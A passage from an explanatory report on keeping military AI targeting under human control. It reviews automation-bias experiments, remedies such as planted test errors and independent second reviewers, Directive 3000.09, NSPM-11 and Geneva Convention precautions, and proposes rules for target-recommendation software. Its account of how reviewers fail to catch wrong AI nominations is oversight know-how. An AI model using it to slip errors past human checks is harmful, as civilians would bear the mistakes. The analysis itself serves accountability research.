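On average, these participants overruled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice, which casts doubt on the assumption that adding a person makes a system safer. A person may still be worth having if the few errors they catch are the worst ones, such as a school on a target list, but average accuracy doesn't show whether they catch those.

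### What the remedies achieve

**Training** has the most encouraging evidence, but none of these studies tested it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may explain their results. However, the cadets' individual AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The academy also selects its students, so they may have differed from the civilians before their first class. To test training, researchers would have to give a course to a random half of the cadets before the experiment. Professional training in general does not guarantee that people will reject wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed automation bias towards a language model even when it was wrong.

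**Displayed confidence** changes behaviour, at least when it is a statement about how well tested the adviser is. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was labelled as having finished its testing and 4.6% when it wasn't. The matching civilians responded almost the same way to both labels. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, which it would be if the label indicated accuracy, but in the experiment a well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. A label can therefore steer officers, and a system that displays high confidence in a wrong target could make them less likely to catch the error. A confidence score for each target might have a different effect from a general statement about testing, and the Australian researchers suggest trying one.

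Explanations also increase trust in the machine relative to people. In the Israeli study, more detailed information closed the gap in trust between software and human intelligence officers. This added trust helps if the software is right. To test whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers would have to attach plausible explanations to wrong targets. If Lavender had listed the calls behind a nomination, for example, every call could have been real and the target still wrong, because the phone had passed from a militant to his brother. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that designs work best when they get users to verify the output independently, and that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

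**A second reviewer** could greatly reduce errors if they didn't know what the first had decided. If each of two cadets followed wrong advice 8% of the time, independently of the other, both would do so in fewer than 1% of cases. But cadets switched almost as often for a human analyst (6.1%) as for an algorithm (6.5%). In the nine-country survey, even people with perfect practice scores changed their answer about 24% of the time when a well-trained human analyst advised them. A reviewer who sees a colleague's approval is therefore likely to rely on it. Armies could have the second reviewer decide before seeing the first's decision, and give that person a different source so that one outdated record can't mislead both.

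**Planted false cases** would let a working unit test its reviewers the way these experiments tested their participants. Staff would slip known errors into the queue, such as a school recorded as a barracks, and remove them before anyone could act on them. If reviewers approved nine out of 50 planted errors, their commander would learn that they were doing no better than the civilians in the cadet study. None of the experiments described here tried this in a real headquarters. Planted errors might also make reviewers distrust correct labels, since many of the Australian trainees said that once they had noticed one wrong label, they stopped trusting the rest.

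How obvious the planted errors are could matter a great deal. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which people lost trust in an aid that failed on easy targets, even though it was perfect on hard ones. They also cite a luggage-screening study in which people found more threats when the software's false alarms were for objects that looked nothing like threats. Obvious errors might keep reviewers alert or lead them to stop trusting the system. Planted errors that resemble the system's real ones seem safer, and would also give a better measure of how reviewers handle real errors.

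### From a screen to a targeting cell

The cadets spent about 12 minutes on a survey for a small bonus in their course. They were in no danger, and no superior was waiting for an answer. Real stakes might make people more careful. The Israeli participants became warier of the software when a strike would do more collateral damage, and Holbrook's participants were less likely to reverse a judgement that the people in the image were civilians. But fear and pressure from superiors could equally make people hurry or defer.

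A bigger difference is how often the machine is wrong. In several of these experiments it was wrong about half the time, and an army would presumably abandon a system that bad. If a fielded system is wrong once in 50 cases, a reviewer may approve dozens of good recommendations before seeing a bad one. Such steady accuracy tends to increase automation bias, so the cadets' 8% could well be too low for a targeting cell.

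The cadet study also covers only errors of commission, and could not record what people miss when the software raises no alarm. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and testing that kind of trust would require bad records with no warning attached. The sonar study comes closer to such a test because its software left some real targets unmarked.

The cadet study built in two of the four conditions for human control. The cadets had independent information, because they could examine the aircraft themselves, and they could always reject the advice. The study therefore tested how well people notice an error when the evidence is in front of them. The reviewers in Gaza did not have the evidence in front of them, and apparently neither did those who approved the Minab target. Time varied only between seven and ten seconds, and the shorter rounds also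 hid more of the aircraft, so the study can't isolate the effect of haste. The face-matching study varied time separately, but it had few machine errors to catch.

Almost none of this research tests the last condition, enough staff with the authority to halt an attack. The sonar study tested one part of it, whether tired people can still do the work. The cadets decided alone, and nobody could overrule them. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams to study what happens when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm too much. Such experiments could also test whether a junior analyst who spots an error can persuade a superior to stop an attack.

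## Which of these uses the rules on human control cover

Written rules partly determine whether a junior analyst can stop an attack. The United States has a detailed policy on human control of weapons, Directive 3000.09, and governments have discussed an international agreement at the United Nations. Both deal mainly with weapons that choose their own targets. The reported errors in Gaza and the one at Minab began earlier in the targeting process, when software or an old database put the wrong person or building on a list.

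### What "appropriate" judgment requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. The central rule of the latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow people to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", which CNN notes leaves the word open to interpretation. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the cadet study, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that it was meant to adapt to new technology.

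The rules are vague because some uses leave more time for human judgment than others. A sailor can't judge each burst from a Phalanx gun, but a commander sending a drone to search a wood has time to consider the decision. However, the vagueness also lets an army call almost any arrangement appropriate.

The directive's other requirements are more specific:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
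- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. Otherwise it has to break off or ask the operator.
- Trained operators must be able to see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off.
- The relevant staff must be able to audit its data sources.

The Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". That phrase isn't in the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive allows such weapons and subjects some of them to an extra review.

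### Who has to ask permission

In that review, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

Whether a weapon needs the review depends on who picks the target. If a pilot picks the lorry with the rocket launcher and the drone follows it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the crew tells the drone to attack any launcher of that model, it is autonomous, because a type of vehicle doesn't count as a "specific target group" under the directive, though a particular column of tanks would. The drones of Operation Spiderweb would have been a hard case, since the bombers parked on one airfield could count as either a particular group or a type.

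The directive binds only the US military, but applying it to the cases in earlier sections shows what it would catch:

| System | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Drone that follows a target its pilot picked | No |
| Phalanx, or Patriot in automatic mode, defending a crewed ship or base against missiles | No, if an operator can intervene |
| Turret that fires at soldiers by itself | Yes |
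| Drone that searches a wood for any launcher | Yes |
| Maven, or software that scores people as Lavender did | Outside the directive altogether |

The defensive exemption covers only weapons meant for use against equipment, so the turret doesn't qualify. Because the exemption depends on intended use, a Patriot battery would remain exempt even if it mistook a Tornado jet for a missile. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including testing.

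The review may have had little practical effect. Breaking Defense cites a 2019 Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet needed it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had waived the review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive it for urgent military need. Later Pentagon statements were more ambiguous. Congress has since added a provision on notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

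### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* warned that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The memo may have signalled less interest in that requirement, but it doesn't seem to have repealed the 2023 directive. CNN reported that the directive was still in effect, and in June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it.

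That order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), set a 90-day deadline, which passed on 3 September, and required yearly reviews after that. No revised text appears to be public.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Pete Hegseth that a hasty update could put American troops and allies at risk. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also warned that an enemy might trick a rushed system into causing an incident, hoping the host country would then close its bases to US forces. He also asked how the new text would guard against the risks of acting on recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 text doesn't cover.

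For those systems, the most useful part of the June memorandum may be its definition of "controllable". All AI that national security agencies adopt must let people "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". This is close to noticing and overriding, and it applies to Maven as much as to a drone. But the memorandum doesn't specify how much time or information a person needs, and it also directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

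### The kill chain, step by step

The rules reach the steps of an attack very unevenly:

| Step | Directive 3000.09 | Laws of war: precautions in attack | UN talks on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, fix, track | Only functions built into a weapon | Yes, where planners rely on the results | Only as part of such a weapon |
| Target | Only if the weapon itself selects | Yes | Only if the weapon itself selects |
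| Engage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess | No | Indirectly, through what planners should know next time | No |

Oddly, whether the directive covers the work in the first row depends on which system does it. The directive counts cueing targets to an operator and prioritizing them among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon has to test a missile battery's own computer under the directive when it does this work. The directive doesn't apply when Maven does the same work for that battery, because it excludes systems that are not weapons.

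The UN talks have a similar limit because they take place in a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. A scoring system that only produces names would fall outside the group's subject, however many strikes followed. In September 2025, 42 states told the group that they wanted "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. "Meaningful" sounds stricter than "appropriate", but neither word specifies how long an officer must look at a target. NATO's principles, which The Cove also quotes, cover AI in defence generally and so apply to more of the chain, but their call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" is no more precise.

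### Do the rules only guard the trigger?

Critics can fairly argue that these policies keep the decision to fire under human control but leave other military uses of AI largely unrestricted. The Tomahawks that hit the Minab school flew to coordinates that people had approved, so a senior review of autonomous weapons would not have applied. An army could comply with such a policy while software selected which buildings its officers considered.

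CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing the gap by widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that commands other weapons. It argues that such software already meets the directive's test of selecting and engaging targets, but that people are used to applying the test to flying weapons. The change would matter if an army let a system like Maven order strikes by itself. It would have less effect on the cases in Gaza and Iran, because the proposed definition still covers only software that acts "without further intervention by a human operator", so a single click of approval would exclude the software.

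The best reply to the critics is that a broader rule already exists. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Woodcock and Dorsey also cite the Pentagon's law of war manual for this duty. The duty applies whether the planner used Maven, a spreadsheet or a paper map. The Pentagon also has a 230-page manual of procedures for identifying and approving targets, which *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) made more widely known.

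This reply is right about the law's scope, so nobody can defend a careless nomination by pointing out that the software wasn't a weapon. But the law requires only "feasible" precautions, and Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if fast, AI-supported campaigns become normal, lawyers may start to judge a commander's precautions by that pace. Suppose an army chooses to strike 1,000 sites in a day and has staff to spend ten minutes on each. It might then argue that ten minutes was all that was feasible, although it could have struck 200 sites and spent 50 minutes on each. The duty has little force unless courts and commanders count the choice of pace as one of the precautions.

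Enforcement is weak too. Crootof accepts that people who kill civilians without acting wilfully should not face criminal charges, but this leaves victims of such accidents with no legal right to a remedy. Crootof therefore wants states to compensate them, which would also give armies a reason to prevent further mistakes.

### What Congress has done

On 16 September 2026, witnesses likewise told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under people's control, Oliverio reported. By that June, NOTUS reports, the Senate's version of the annual defence act would have forbidden the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also have banned the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and required the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel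 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the committee's approval of its text.

The provision on planning would apply the directive's central phrase to the steps the directive leaves out. The phrase would still be weak, because the bill doesn't describe what the judgment would involve. A planner who glanced at each of 50 targets could claim to have exercised it. Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also find important gaps in Congress's proposals for protecting civilians.

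The previous year's act may cover decision support in a different way. It requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Such an assessment could show that a model often leaves items out of its summaries, but not whether officers check those summaries.

### Rules for software that recommends

More useful rules would say what has to happen between a recommendation and its approval. Five candidates follow from the cases, and they differ a lot in what they would fix:

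| Rule | Condition of control it would help restore | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Time | Large for long lists of names, small for a few sites |
| Record of what the reviewer opened | None directly, but it shows whether reviewers used their time and information | Almost none |
| Expiry dates on target data | Independent information | Some hours for old, fixed targets |
| Audit of a sample of strikes | Independent information, for later strikes | None before the strike |
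| Tested way to switch off | A means to stop, and staff who can work without the software | A slow day in each exercise |

**Minimum review time** is the easiest rule to write. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours to review, or a little over eight hours for each of 20 people. That would barely have slowed the first day of the Iran campaign if the reported staff of 20 did nothing else. The 37,000 names attributed to Lavender would take about 6,200 hours, 30 times as long as at 20 seconds each. The rule would therefore slow mass nomination far more than an ordinary strike plan, which may be its main benefit. But it can't ensure that reviewers check the right thing. Reviewers at Minab had years, and an officer given only a name and a score could wait ten minutes and learn nothing.

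**Records of what the reviewer saw** take little effort to keep because the software can make them automatically. If reviewers had opened only the database entry for 900 of 1,000 targets, an investigator could find that out from the log in an afternoon. Reviewers might respond by opening files without reading them, so investigators would also need to compare the log with results, such as how often each reviewer rejects a target.

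**Expiry dates** would have helped most at Minab, if renewing a record had required a newer outside source. Suppose 300 of 1,000 fixed targets have expired records and each takes half an hour to recheck. Twenty analysts would finish in seven and a half hours, and the other 700 strikes could go ahead meanwhile. Expiry dates would help less when the target is a person, because week-old intelligence about a person can be as wrong as intelligence from a year ago.

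Reviewers would learn from audits how often the system is wrong, which the officers using Lavender had stopped measuring. But audits need people to do them, and the Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-harm staff before the war.

**A tested way to switch off the software** has to include a way to continue the work without it, as the Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude showed. A rule could require regular exercises without the software.

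The directive already has rough versions of several of these rules for autonomous weapons. Before troops receive such a weapon, officials must confirm that someone will monitor changes in its "data inputs" and that operators have clear procedures for deactivating it. The Pentagon could set the same requirements for software that nominates or ranks targets without deciding whether that software is a weapon.

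Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing. Commanders will object that an enemy without such rules can strike first. That objection is strong for missile defence and for launchers about to move, but much weaker for fixed sites, so a minimum review time and an expiry date could apply to fixed sites first.
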